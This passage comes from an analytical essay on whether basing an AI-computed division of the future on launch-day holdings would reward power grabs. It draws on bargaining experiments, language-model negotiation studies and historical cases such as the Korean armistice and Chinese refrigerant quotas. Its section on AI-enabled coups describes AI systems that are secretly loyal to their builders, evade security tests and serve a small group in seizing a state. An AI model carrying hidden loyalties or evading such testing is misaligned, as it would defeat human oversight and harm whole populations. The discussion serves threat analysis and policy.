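Whether anyone would try to capture the project depends on what they expect to get by leaving it alone. Suppose a successful attempt brings all 10,000 units and a failed one leaves the plotters with 1. With logarithmic utility, a party that expects 5,000 units from the bargain will try only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent. For a group that expects 100 units the threshold is 50 per cent, and for one that expects 10 units it is 25 per cent. With linear utility, these thresholds fall to 50, 1 and 0.1 per cent. The bargain therefore deters a great power that expects a large share much more than a small group that expects almost nothing.

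Timing also affects how people try to gain power. If the most important stage of AI development takes 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, parties that learn of the bargain when that stage begins have little time to build factories or power stations. They can seize existing ones much faster. A late announcement would leave less time for every kind of preparation, but it might shift the remaining effort from building towards theft and threats.

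### Coups with AI

A conventional coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could replace these people, which would allow a very small group, or even one person, to take over a state. They describe three ways this might happen, and a launch-day baseline would reward each one differently.

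A head of state or military commander could seize power by replacing human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. This might not make the state stronger against other states. But if the computed bargain treats each state as a single party and lets its ruler speak for it, he gains control of the whole country's share. If it treats citizens as separate parties, he can still worsen what they would get without an agreement, because they now depend on him for their safety and property. Giving each citizen a fixed share would remove both rewards, provided the AI learned what citizens want from the citizens themselves. The ruler would still enjoy his power until launch, and most rulers who have seized power wanted it for reasons unrelated to a bargain.

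The leaders of an AI project could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Under a launch-day baseline, these hidden forces would help their owners only if the bargaining AI knew about them. The AI might detect them if it were good enough at measuring what would happen without a deal, or their owners could reveal them just before launch, too late for anyone to respond. The greatest danger is that the bargaining AI itself is secretly loyal to its builders, who would then control the result under every baseline. The other parties might not discover this until the AI had begun to act.

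The remaining route is exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, building power until they could stage a coup. A launch-day baseline would encourage this route most directly, because the group might gain from being able to stage a coup even if it never attempted one.

The reward could be very large if the AI treated the group as a separate party. Suppose the group has a 20 per cent chance of taking everything, and the rest of the world, acting as one party, has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it and keeping everything. With logarithmic utility, an attempt is worth only about 6 units to the group. If the bargain gave the two parties equal weight, the group would get about 40 units under the equal-gain rule, 2,150 under Nash, 2,600 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 4,570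 under equal sacrifice.

This reverses the earlier ranking of the rules. Because equal sacrifice keeps the division close to equal, a party gains very little by becoming stronger, but a small group gains a great deal by becoming a party at all. A designer could prevent this by giving the group no more weight than its number of members justifies. Without such a limit, a launch-day bargain could make coups less common just before launch, since plotters would do better to wait for their share, but it could also give many more groups a reason to become capable of a coup. Some of them might attempt one anyway, because they had misjudged their chances or feared that someone was about to stop them.

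*AI-Enabled Coups* analyses possible events, so it can show that these routes are plausible but not how many people would take them. It recommends that AI developers set and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, check those systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. These recommendations do not depend on how anyone intends to divide the future. Wider access would also reduce what a party could gain from exclusive control under a launch-day baseline, since an ability that every party has gives none of them an advantage over the others.

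## Laboratory experiments on bargaining power

The case against a launch-day baseline assumes that a better disagreement payoff brings a better bargain, and that people will spend resources to improve that payoff. Experimenters have tested the first assumption many times, usually with students dividing small sums of money. Subjects with a better disagreement payoff do get more, but the gain is usually smaller than theory predicts. There is less evidence on the second assumption, and the most direct evidence comes from a footnote.

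### What a better fallback brings

Most people's utility should be close to linear for small sums, so the standard bargaining rules all make the same prediction as in the earlier linear example. Adding £1 to your fallback should raise your payoff by 50p, and moving £1 from the other person's fallback to yours should raise it by the full £1.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, tested this on 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen. Pairs of subjects divided £10. Before bargaining, each subject spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and every correct string added 15p to their fallback, the amount they would get without an agreement. One member of each pair had shorter strings to encode, so the fallbacks were usually unequal. They averaged about £4.30 for the stronger member and £2.60 for the weaker, and both members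 knew both fallbacks.

Half the subjects then made one demand each, simultaneously. If a pair's demands totalled more than £10, both people got only their fallbacks. The other half had about two minutes to exchange offers. In just under a quarter of pairs, one person's fallback was above £5, so an equal split would have given that person less than their fallback. The table gives the estimated gain from moving £1 of fallback from the other person to oneself, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

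| | Single demands | Open bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Both fallbacks below half | £0.27 (0.01 to 0.53) | £0.67 (0.40 to 0.94) |
| One fallback above half | £0.70 (0.51 to 0.89) | £0.82 (0.63 to 1.01) |

The data were consistent with the full response that theory predicts only in open bargaining with one fallback above half. The shortfall looks smaller when measured by final shares. In open bargaining, the stronger person got 56 per cent of the money on average, while the average fallbacks implied about 58.5 per cent.

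Earlier experiments found a similar pattern. In 2013 Anbarci and Feltovich ran a version in which a random draw set each subject's fallback between 5 and 45 per cent of the money, so an equal split always gave both subjects more than their fallbacks. Subjects responded to the fallbacks about 40 per cent as strongly as predicted when each made a single demand, and 60 per cent as strongly in open bargaining. Of the older studies they review, one by Fischer and colleagues implies about three-quarters of the predicted response, and one by Kahn and Murnighan implies between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the measure.

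### Why people hold back

People's tendency to settle on an equal split explains much of this result. When both fallbacks were below half of the amount being divided, 54 per cent of agreements reached through single demands and 42 per cent of those reached through open bargaining were exactly equal. When one fallback was above half, these figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. People with a moderate advantage often gave it up, but few accepted less than they could have had by refusing.

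An equal split is also a safe guess about what a stranger will ask for. This matters most when each person makes a single demand, because asking for slightly too much prevents an agreement. Only 62 per cent of pairs making single demands reached an agreement, compared with 80 per cent in open bargaining, where people can test what the other side will accept. That probably explains why subjects used their advantage more when they could exchange offers.

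Risk aversion doesn't explain the shortfall. Under the standard forms of risk aversion that Anbarci and Feltovich considered, moving £1 from one bargainer's fallback to the other's should still gain the second bargainer at least £1. Their 2013 results fit a simple model in which people care about what the other person receives. Anbarci and Feltovich do not try to settle how much of the effect comes from concern for fairness and how much from the convenience of an obvious answer.

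If people split things equally only because they need some way to coordinate, they will no longer need to once an AI announces the division. But if they think equal splits are fair, they may object to an AI that divides things any other way. An experiment that Hoffman and Spitzer ran in 1982 suggests that fairness, or at least embarrassment, can strongly influence how people bargain. Their subjects often split the money equally even when one of them could have had about 80 per cent of it without an agreement. But they bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the result together, so the stronger person could not take the money anonymously.

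People also make more use of an advantage they think they deserve. *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (Feltovich, 2019) compared subjects whose fallbacks depended on their performance in a task with subjects who did the same task but got random fallbacks. Those who had earned their bargaining position responded more to it. In a 1985 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, how people got their advantage mattered less than whether the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable.

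A published launch-day baseline would be such an instruction. Every party would learn from it that what it holds on launch day counts, including anything it might otherwise have felt awkward about using. Human bargainers might still discount territory that someone had stolen the month before, but an AI would do so only if its designers had told it to.

### Fallbacks that matter only if someone would leave

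Some economists think theory overpredicts because it treats every fallback as a disagreement payoff. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, studied options that a bargainer can take by going elsewhere. They analysed the bargaining as a game with explicit moves and found that such an option should affect the deal only if the bargainer would really leave. Suppose two people would split 100 equally if neither had anywhere else to go. An option worth 30 to one of them changes nothing, because 50 is better than 30. An option worth 60 gets its owner 60, just enough to stop them leaving. If the same options were disagreement payoffs, and the other person had nothing, the usual formula would give the owner 65 and 80.

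In the experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) also found support for it when they compared several bargaining theories with the agreements that subjects reached. Subjects agreed on equal division most often, even when their positions were very unequal. Of the theories compared, Binmore and colleagues' prediction, called "deal-me-out", was closest to the agreements on average.

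Deal-me-out fits the Aberdeen results only partly. It explains why behaviour changed so much once a fallback passed half the money, but it implies that fallbacks below half should have no effect. In open bargaining, those fallbacks had two-thirds of the effect that the usual theory predicts.

A designer could program an AI to use deal-me-out. In the linear example, where two parties divide 100, a party would then gain nothing by raising its fallback from 20 to 50 or by destroying a weak rival's resources. Above 50, each extra unit of fallback would bring it one more unit of the future, twice the return under the equal-gain rule. Most parties would have less reason to arm, but a party that could almost take half by itself would have more.

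### Whether people work for a stronger position

The Aberdeen subjects earned their fallbacks before they bargained, so their effort was a mild form of arming. In half of the rounds, they earned 15p for each string they encoded and did not bargain afterwards. In the other half, each string added 15p to their fallback, the amount they would receive if they failed to agree on how to divide £10. If they did agree, a string should in theory have been worth 7.5p, but Anbarci and Feltovich estimate that it was worth about 4p.

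Subjects therefore had much less reason to work before bargaining, so one would expect them to encode fewer strings. Anbarci and Feltovich report in a footnote that they found only weak evidence of this. People worked almost as hard for a better bargaining position as they did for wages, although their work in the bargaining rounds added nothing to the £10 they would divide.

This supports the idea that people will work to improve a fallback, even at a reduced rate of return. It does not show how much money they would spend or how much risk they would take, because the participants had little else to do with their five minutes. They also could not damage the other person's fallback, which is the kind of arming that a bargain newly rewards in the linear example.

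### Paying to fight and paying to avoid it

Other experiments involve real spending on conflict, but most bear only indirectly on arming before a settlement. In *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) let one player, the proposer, offer the other, the responder, a payment to avoid a costly conflict. In theory, if an accepted offer is binding, the responder should accept a small payment, so the settlement should strongly favour the proposer. If it isn't binding, the responder could take the money and fight anyway, so the proposer should offer nothing.

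Binding offers reduced conflict. Proposers were more generous than predicted, but responders still rejected 30 per cent of the offers, and each rejection led to a conflict that hurt both sides. Non-binding offers also helped, but less. An early version of the paper, *Make him an offer he can't refuse* (2010), attributes about half of the benefit from non-binding offers to subjects spending less on the conflicts that still took place. It attributes 98 per cent of the benefit from binding offers to avoiding conflicts altogether, but a later version of the analysis lowered this to 87 per cent.

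In this design, participants try to settle first and spend on the conflict only if that fails, so they cannot arm to get a better settlement. The result is more useful as a warning that parties may reject a bargain. Almost a third of responders turned down a deal that they should have accepted according to theory, and a party that felt the same way about a bargain computed by the AI might try to stop the launch.

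Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, compared pairs of subjects who made their own demands with pairs who received an outside proposal, as if from a mediator. When subjects made their own demands, conflict became more likely as their fighting strengths became more unequal. When they received a proposal, the balance of strength made no difference to how often they fought.

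When unequal players did agree on their own demands, the weaker one often got almost the whole surplus, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's summary of the experiment. For example, if a fight is worth 60 to the stronger player and 10 to the weaker, and a peaceful division is worth 100 in total, the surplus is 30. The equal-gain rule would split it evenly, giving them 75 and 25. Giving it all to the weaker player leaves them with 60 and 40, which is also the deal-me-out division. The stronger player then gets only what it could have expected from fighting.

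The mediator's proposal is closer to a computed bargain than the players' own demands are, since neither player writes the terms. Mediation avoided conflict better than player demands when strength was very unequal, but could cause more conflict when strength was balanced. The weaker player also started fights more often than the stronger one. Designers who adopt a launch-day baseline to satisfy the strongest parties therefore shouldn't assume that the weaker ones will agree.

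In another experiment, Sheremeta and his coauthors let the parties settle a dispute with a random device. This reduced conflict both between players of similar strength and between very unequal ones. People will sometimes leave a dispute to chance even when one of them is much stronger, which is mildly encouraging for schemes such as the random-dictator lottery.

### When settling means arming again

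McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied adversaries who may meet again and cannot sign a contract limiting arms. Their theory predicts that these adversaries fight more often when the future matters more to them, and the subjects in their experiment did so.

Skaperdas's two-sided arming model helps to explain why. When the two sides settle over a prize of 100, each keeps 37.5 after paying for its arms, while a fight would leave each with 12.5 on average. If the same prize comes up every year and the loser of a fight never returns, the winner keeps all 100 in each later year and needs no arms. Each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting gives it an average of 50 in each later year, compared with 37.5 from settling if arms spending stays the same. Fighting therefore leaves each side 25 worse off this year and 12.5 better off in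 every later year, on average. It is the better choice if all the later years together count for more than two years like the present one.

A computed bargain that nobody can undo would remove this motive to fight. Once it took effect, both sides could stop buying arms and each would get 50 a year from settling, so a fight would have no long-run advantage.

The result may depend on how much damage a fight does. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides have armed. *The Costs of Conflict* adds treatments in which the destruction depends on how heavily they have armed, because the prospect of a more destructive conflict later may make people less willing to fight now. Tingley applies similar logic to the commitment problem and argues that the more a declining party cares about the future, the more reason it has to fight now.

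### Language models as negotiators

Researchers have also begun to test large language models as negotiators. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models play buyer and seller and varied their bargaining power in six scenarios. A party was stronger if it had a better alternative to the deal and less time pressure.

The models mostly did not adjust for these differences. Weak sellers still opened with very high prices, around $235,000 for models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak, the opposite of what theory predicts. Only GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, conceded less when it was strong. The test changed the alternatives and the deadlines together, so it can't isolate the effect of the alternatives. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

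More recent work suggests that the weakness is strategic. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told models what the other side wanted. The models' reasoning reflected this information accurately and early, but the information did not reliably improve their deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how the parties valued what they were dividing. The experiment varied what the models knew about preferences and did not test fallbacks, so it is only indirect evidence about accumulating power.

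More capable models do seem better at the simplest use of a fallback, which is refusing anything worse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in supply-chain negotiations with private information, more capable models captured more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse than no deal.

If language models like those in the first two experiments negotiated for the parties, instead of an AI solving a formula, a party would gain little from a stronger fallback. It might gain from an extreme opening demand, which takes no resources to make. Relying on this weakness in the models to protect against arming would be unwise, because better negotiators would presumably learn to use a strong position.

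### From students to a computed bargain

An AI that applied the equal-gain rule with linear utility would give a party £1 more for every £1 moved from the other party's fallback to its own. The Aberdeen subjects gained between 27p and 82p from the same shift, so they would have gained up to nearly four times as much under the equal-gain rule. The laboratory results may therefore understate the reward for accumulating power before launch.

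These experiments also don't show how much that reward depends on the bargaining rule. With £10 at stake, all the rules recommend nearly the same division, so experiments with such small sums cannot reproduce the wide gaps between the rules' recommendations that appear with logarithmic utilities and a vast future. The 2013 experiment found that moderate changes in the stakes made little difference to behaviour, but the change from £10 to control of the future is far larger.

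The fairness norms that soften bargaining in the laboratory might also make people reluctant to arm. That restraint would probably be weaker if an AI computed the bargain, because somebody who accumulated computing power for ordinary commercial reasons would get a larger share without having to ask for it or sign for it in front of the person who got less. Laboratory results also depend on the restraint of the average student, whereas a few unrestrained parties could be enough to make all the others arm in self-defence.

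Equal splits were popular in the laboratory as long as they cost nobody money. If large organisations behave similarly, many parties with a moderate lead might accept fixed equal shares, but a party confident of taking more than half by force probably would not. Whether they do behave similarly is very uncertain, because leaders of states and companies, unlike anonymous students, answer to other people for what they give away.

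Subjects in these experiments also cannot change the bargaining procedure. A student in Aberdeen could work harder at the encoding task, demand more or refuse to agree, but could not rewrite the program that divided the £10. Parties to a bargain computed by an AI might be able to take control of the AI or change its rule, so the experiments leave out what could be the most valuable form of arming.

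## Historical cases in which holdings on a coming date set the shares

Nobody has launched a computed bargain, but people have several times known in advance that what they held on a certain date would decide what they kept afterwards. Two of the cases below are ceasefires that left each army with the ground it stood on. The other two are peacetime schemes that based later subsidies or production limits on what farmers and factories were producing at the time. These rules set shares directly from holdings, so they are cruder than the bargaining rules above, which use holdings only to work out a disagreement point.

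### The armistice line in Korea

Talks to end the Korean War began in July 1951 between the United Nations Command (UNC), the American-led force defending South Korea, and its Chinese and North Korean opponents. They had to agree where to draw the line between the armies, and as of what date. *The Resumption of Negotiations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the period (Hermes 1966, *Truce Tent and Fighting Front*) available at Korean War Online, shows that the UNC's preferred date depended on what it expected to hold. In late October 1951 the UNC wanted the town of Kaesong, which its opponents held, and was ready to draw a line at once. As its chances of getting the town faded, it proposed to wait and use the line of contact, where the armies faced each other, on the day of signing, since the situation might have improved by then.

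The Communist delegates wanted to fix the line immediately. Matthew Ridgway, the United Nations Command's commander, objected that this would amount to a ceasefire while the talks continued, and one Communist negotiator admitted that it would. Washington told Ridgway to accept anyway, but with a time limit. Under the agreement of 27 November, the existing line of contact would become the armistice line if the two sides settled everything else within 30 days. They didn't, so the armistice line was based on the line of contact at signing instead.

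| Period | What would determine the line | Fighting on the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23–27 November 1951, while staff officers mapped the front | Line of contact at that moment | An attack to take a disputed hill |
| The next 30 days | The mapped line, if the sides signed in time | Front largely quiet |
| Late December 1951 to mid-1953 | Line of contact at signing, date unknown | Many small battles for hills and outposts |
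| July 1953 | Line of contact at signing, date close | Communist offensive |

The disputed hill is a small but clear example of the incentive. Both sides claimed it, so the United Nations Command (UNC) negotiator telephoned the officer on top, who confirmed that his unit was still there. An interpreter then overheard a Chinese general telling his staff officer, "never mind. It will be ours tonight." The UNC alerted its troops but lost the hill, and the next day its negotiator had to move the line.

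Once the officers had finished the map, taking more ground would gain nothing unless the talks ran past their deadline. Time's *Battle of Korea* reported that a lieutenant told his men there would be no more combat patrols, that artillery would fire only at enemy artillery, and that the infantry would fight only to repel an attack. Washington had told Ridgway to keep up the military pressure, so the lull seems to have gone further than American leaders intended. The mapped line probably doesn't fully explain the lull, since there was snow on the ground and soldiers who expect a ceasefire within weeks have other reasons to avoid risks.

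When the 30 days ran out, the incentive to take ground returned, yet for most of the next year and a half the two sides launched few large operations and fought over individual hills, such as Old Baldy and White Horse. This may be partly because nobody knew when the armistice would be signed. A hill captured in the spring of 1952 would count only if its captors could hold it until then. Hermes instead says the intensity of the fighting depended on how the talks were going, because each side used limited attacks to make the other more reasonable. On that account, the armies were fighting for concessions in the talks as well as for ground.

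July 1953 fits the incentive better. According to the chapter *Finale*, also at Korean War Online, full talks resumed on 10 July, as a Communist offensive was about to begin. For several days the Communist delegates asked for guarantees about South Korea's behaviour and put off a final agreement. Hermes thinks they were unlikely to settle before the offensive ended, whatever answers they got. On 19 July, with the front stable again, they said they were ready to finish and asked to redraw the line. Staff officers from both sides then haggled over it until the early hours of 23 July, sometimes both claiming the same hill.

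The offensive changed only parts of the line. In many places there had been little or no recent action, and the officers could mark the front easily. The attack may also have been partly a warning to South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee. He had released Korean prisoners who didn't want to go back to the North, which the Communist side regarded as a breach of earlier understandings, and some of the fighting took place in a sector held by a South Korean corps.

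Admiral Turner Joy, who led the UNC delegation in 1951, had a different complaint about the November agreement. He believed it prolonged the war by a full year, because it removed the military pressure that might have made the other side settle. Hermes leaves open whether he was right. The agreement's 30-day limit was meant to prevent this. Once it expired, either side could again gain by attacking, although the line on the map may have kept some of its psychological hold. Washington had also expected no major gains of ground during the 30 days, and air and naval attacks could continue. Much of the later argument was about prisoners of war, a dispute the line did not cause. Joy's figure of a year therefore looks like a guess. But his point matters for any fixed shares, since a party that can't lose anything by waiting has less reason to hurry.

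### Villages in Vietnam

The Paris agreement of January 1973 stopped the armies in South Vietnam where they stood. The parties knew the terms well in advance, because negotiators had drafted the agreement the previous autumn, according to the UK government's *Vietnam case study*. They had much less notice of the exact hour, since the chief negotiators initialled the text on 23 January and the ceasefire took effect at 8 a.m. Saigon time on 28 January. In the 48 hours before the ceasefire, communist forces attacked more than 400 villages and hamlets.

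Americans called the operation Landgrab 73. According to *The Second Civil War, 1973–1975*, the communists aimed to occupy government-held land and the people living there, then wait for the international teams that would monitor the ceasefire. They expected these teams to confirm that the territory was theirs. Attacking so close to the ceasefire gave the defenders almost no time to respond within the rules.

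South Vietnam's army responded by breaking the rules and fighting on after the ceasefire began. By 7 February it had retaken all the hamlets, which the attackers had held for less than two weeks. When the ceasefire took effect, Saigon controlled about 75 per cent of the territory and 85 per cent of the population, according to the History.com article *Cease-fire goes into effect* (2009). The CIA estimated North Vietnamese strength in the South at 145,000 men, about the same as a year earlier, which suggests the scramble for territory relied on troops already there.

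The agreement had a similar rule for weapons. *Vietnam from Cease-Fire to Capitulation* (Le Gro, 1981) explains that the South Vietnamese parties could replace arms lost or worn out after the ceasefire only piece for piece. Saigon therefore could not hold more weapons than it had when the ceasefire began, so the United States rushed in weapons beforehand. These deliveries are closer to arming in the economists' sense than the attacks on villages were, because they took nothing from the other side. The restriction did not cover Soviet and Chinese aid to North Vietnam, which continued.

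It is hard to separate the effect of the ceasefire rule from the expectation of more war. Few Vietnamese leaders on any side expected the agreement to bring more than a brief pause, and villages and weapons would be useful when fighting resumed, regardless of what the monitors recorded. The plan to wait for the monitors suggests that the communists valued official recognition, and the rush in the last two days is consistent with a deadline. But under any ceasefire, even one that ignored final positions, those two days would have been the last chance to move without violating it.

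### Planting for the next farm law

American crop subsidies provide much better measurements. Khandelwal (2005), in *Are U.S. Agricultural Subsidies Amber or Green?*, explains that the 1996 farm law based payments on each farm's average planting in 1991–95, known as its base acreage, instead of on what the farm was currently growing. Farmers could not prepare, because the proposal appeared in June 1995, when the planting season was nearly over. In 2002 a new law let them replace the old base with their average for 1998–2001. Farmers who guessed that this was coming would have had a reason to plant more of the most heavily subsidized crops, and once it had happened, they could expect it to happen again.

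Khandelwal looked for this in a government survey of farms. The results suggest that farmers did anticipate the change, most clearly in 2001, when they acted as if it had a 42 per cent chance of happening. Khandelwal estimates that their anticipation distorted cotton and rice acreage by only 1.4 to 2.3 per cent, and would have distorted it by 3.5 to 5.8 per cent if they had been certain of an update.

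Hendricks and Sumner (2014), in *The Effects of Policy Expectations on Crop Supply*, simulated the same incentive for corn and soybeans in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana. They assumed that an update would use a four-year average, so one extra acre of corn this year would add a quarter of an acre to the farm's future base. Their figures imply that this quarter-acre brings in about $17 a year if crop prices are low and subsidies therefore high. That income is worth about $59 today, after discounting over the twelve years of the next two farm laws and assuming a 50 per cent chance of an update in each. The corn sells for about $674, so the prospect of an update increases the return on an acre of corn by roughly 9 per cent.

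If corn acreage rises by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the return, farmers would plant 2.6 per cent more corn. But the extra corn mostly replaces soybeans, which also build up a base, worth about 5 per cent of their sale price. Taking this into account, Hendricks and Sumner find that corn acreage rises by only 1.5 per cent and soybean acreage falls by 1.8 per cent. When crop prices are high and the subsidies smaller, corn acreage rises by 0.7 per cent and soybean acreage falls by 0.8 per cent. They expect larger effects for cotton and rice, which had higher subsidies and fewer subsidised substitutes.

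The response also levels off as farmers become surer of an update. A farmer who expects the government to recalculate the base in the next law will usually expect another recalculation in the law after that, when this year's planting will stop counting. A bargain that nobody can undo would have no second update to weaken the incentive.

These percentages are model estimates, not observations of what farmers planted. The surveys that Hendricks and Sumner review are broadly consistent with a modest effect. In one, about 4 per cent of Iowa farmers said they had adjusted their acreage in anticipation of an update, compared with 15.7 per cent of cotton farmers in Mississippi. A laboratory experiment found no statistically significant response, although its participants also had to consider that the programme might end. Subsidies can also increase planting for unrelated reasons, for example by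 making it easier for farmers to borrow or take risks. Studies that only compare payments with output can't separate these effects from planting for a future base.

### Refrigerants and the years that set the quota

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are climate-warming gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators. The Kigali Amendment, which governments agreed in October 2016, required China and many other developing countries to freeze their production and use of HFCs in 2024 and then cut them in stages, reaching an 80 per cent reduction in 2045. According to notes by China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment (生态环境部) on the draft 2024 quota plan, the country's starting level is its average for 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of its baseline for the older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing.

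Chinese firms therefore had more than three years' notice of which years would count for the country. They also had good reason to expect that each firm's quota would depend on its sales, and they had seen prices rise when the government introduced quotas for the older gases. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reports that some producers sped up construction to be ready before the baseline period. In 2019 the industry added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, the main refrigerant for home air conditioners, 60,000 tonnes of R125 and 30,000 tonnes of R134a.

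A price war followed. Reporters from Securities Times (证券时报) interviewed the main producers as the baseline period ended. Juhua, one of the largest, had increased its outside sales of HFCs by 45.67 per cent in 2020 while its prices fell by 31.91 per cent. Firms were quoting 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne for R32 that cost about 18,000 to make. The trade magazine *Supplier Information* (电器供应商情, 2022) predicted that the price war would continue through 2022, because that was the last year that would count towards the baseline.

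Selling at such a loss can make sense as an investment. If a firm's quota equals its average sales over the three years, it has to sell one extra tonne in each year to gain one tonne of annual quota. At a loss of 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a tonne, this costs 12,000 to 18,000 yuan. If the extra quota later earned a profit of 2,000 yuan a year, the firm would recover this in six to nine years, or somewhat later if the first cuts reduced its quota before then.

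So firms did expand output to win quota, as they told the reporters. The ministry also writes that producers kept supplies ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. The size of the expansion is unknown, because nobody appears to have estimated what firms would have produced without the rule. Juhua's 45.67 per cent may partly reflect sales taken from competitors and growing demand. Capacity figures also overstate the effect, since the industry could make 502,000 tonnes of R32 a year by September 2022 but had made only 244,000 tonnes in 2021.

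Demand is the main rival explanation. China makes most of the world's HFCs and, in 2018, made about 80 per cent of its home air conditioners, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Manufacturers were also switching from older refrigerants to R32. Growing demand would explain higher output but not prices below cost. Overcapacity could explain the low prices, since an existing factory may keep running at a loss if it covers its day-to-day expenses. But overcapacity doesn't explain how firms behaved once they had enough quota. A manager at Yonghe, another producer, told Securities Times that the company had stopped making R32 a month or two earlier because its sales to date would probably bring enough quota. Someone at Sanmei, a third producer, asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales would no longer affect the quota.

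Unlike the land in Korea and Vietnam, the total here was not fixed. A firm that sold more raised the country's limit as well as its own share, so Chinese producers as a group received a larger allowance, which lets more HFCs reach the atmosphere. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complained that the baseline "allows too much room for growth", according to VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*. VASA, an Australian trade body, puts the room at up to 15 per cent above current consumption. Some of that comes from the allowance for older refrigerants and would exist even if no firm had padded its sales. The United States avoided this race by basing its companies' allowances on years between 2011 and 2019, according to the EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*.

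### What kept the grabbing in check

In all four cases at least some parties acted because of the coming date, and they tended to act late. The attacks in Vietnam came in the last two days and the Korean offensive in the last month. Khandelwal's evidence of extra planting is strongest for the last year that counted, and the refrigerant makers hurried to finish new plants just before their three years began. A party that acts late gives its rivals less time to respond and has less time to lose what it took.

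In Vietnam, the rival side fought back after the deadline and retook the hamlets the attackers had seized. Parties to a bargain computed by an AI could not reverse the gains from a seizure this way if the result is hard to undo. Basing shares on what each party holds on launch day might therefore reward a last-minute seizure much more reliably than the Paris agreement did.

The farm and refrigerant rules averaged output over several years, which made each year's effort count for less. If a single year's planting had determined the whole base, the calculation that gives 1.5 per cent more corn would give about 6 per cent for that year. Farmers would then have had no such incentive in the other three years, so averaging mostly spreads the distortion across the period. Averaging is far more effective against sudden seizures, because territory that a party took in the last week of a four-year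 period would count for about half a per cent of its value.

Grabbing also brought greater losses or smaller benefits as the parties did more of it. Farmers had to give up one subsidised crop to plant another, Yonghe lost money on every tonne until it had sold enough, and the armies in Korea had to attack prepared positions. A company that buys computing power before a launch, however, can rent it out until then and may lose nothing on it.

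Governments could also limit the grabbing, though China did so late. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* describes a production cap that came two years before the Kigali freeze, when the industry already had about twice the capacity it was using. The ministry later held back part of the national quota to avoid adding to the oversupply. If firms had expected this from the start, they might have fought less hard for sales. If designers kept a similar power over a bargain computed by an AI, the parties would have one more reason to lobby them.

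Historians and reporters are more likely to write about land grabs and price wars than about deadlines that everyone ignored, so these cases probably overstate how often people respond to such a date. The farm studies have less of this problem because they cover farmers whether or not they responded, and they find the smallest effects. They also involve by far the smallest prize, about $59 for an extra acre of corn.

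## Historical cases in which an earlier date set the shares

If setting shares on a future date encourages people to grab more beforehand, one remedy is to count only what they held before they had that incentive. Judges in territorial disputes, the drafters of the Antarctic Treaty and American fishery regulators have all tried this. Their cut-off dates mostly kept later gains out of the final division. It is much less clear that they stopped people from seeking those gains, partly because islands, bases and fish are worth having even when they don't count toward a share.

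### The critical date

When two states claim the same island and no treaty settles who owns it, a court asks which of them has behaved like its owner, for example by licensing fishermen there. On its own, that test would reward a state for sending in builders as soon as a quarrel began. Judges therefore choose a critical date, normally when the dispute took shape, and give little or no weight to what either side did later.

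The International Court of Justice's *The Minquiers and Ecrehos Case* (1953) concerned two groups of islets between Jersey and the French coast. France wanted a critical date of 1839, when it had signed a fishing convention with Britain, although it also relied on its own later acts. Britain wanted December 1950, when the two governments agreed to go to court. The judges accepted neither date, because the dispute over ownership began only when France claimed the Ecrehos in 1886 and the Minquiers in 1888. Britain's date would have worked much like a launch-day baseline, because the court would have counted everything either side did during more than sixty years of open disagreement.

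The court still considered acts after 1886 and 1888, because activity on the islets had grown gradually since long before the dispute and had continued in much the same way. It excluded only acts that a state had taken "with a view to improving the legal position of the Party concerned". The court unanimously awarded both groups of islets to Britain, according to the summary *International Court of Justice* (2009).

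The International Court of Justice (2002) applied a stricter version of this rule to Ligitan and Sipadan, two small islands off Borneo that Indonesia and Malaysia had both claimed in 1969. It would disregard acts after that year unless they were a "normal continuation of prior acts" and the state had not undertaken them to strengthen its case. In 1953 the court had accepted later acts unless their purpose was suspect. Tanaka describes the critical date as particularly important in a later dispute between Malaysia and Singapore as well.

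The exception for normal continuation is meant to separate ordinary activity from grabbing. In the earlier example, where party 1 adds 6 units by its own work and takes 10 by force, the 6 would probably count if the work had started before the dispute. But the exception can be hard to apply. Malaysia had allowed tourist facilities on Sipadan, which Indonesia called a breach of a 1969 promise to leave things as they were. Malaysia replied that visitors came because scuba diving had become popular, and that somebody had to look after them and the island. Both accounts could be true, and the judges largely avoided the question by concentrating on evidence from before 1969.

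That older evidence was modest. Malaysia pointed to rules on collecting turtle eggs dating from 1917, a bird sanctuary set up in 1933 and lighthouses built in the early 1960s. It won by 16 votes to 1, as Del Toro Huerta reports. Courts often accept very little activity as proof of ownership of tiny, empty islands if the other state has done even less, so without a critical date, a few easy acts late in a dispute could decide who owns an island. Even with a critical date, such acts still help a state that completes them before anyone objects. There is no sign that Britain built the lighthouses for this reason, but a state that foresaw a dispute could do so.

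### Why states go on building

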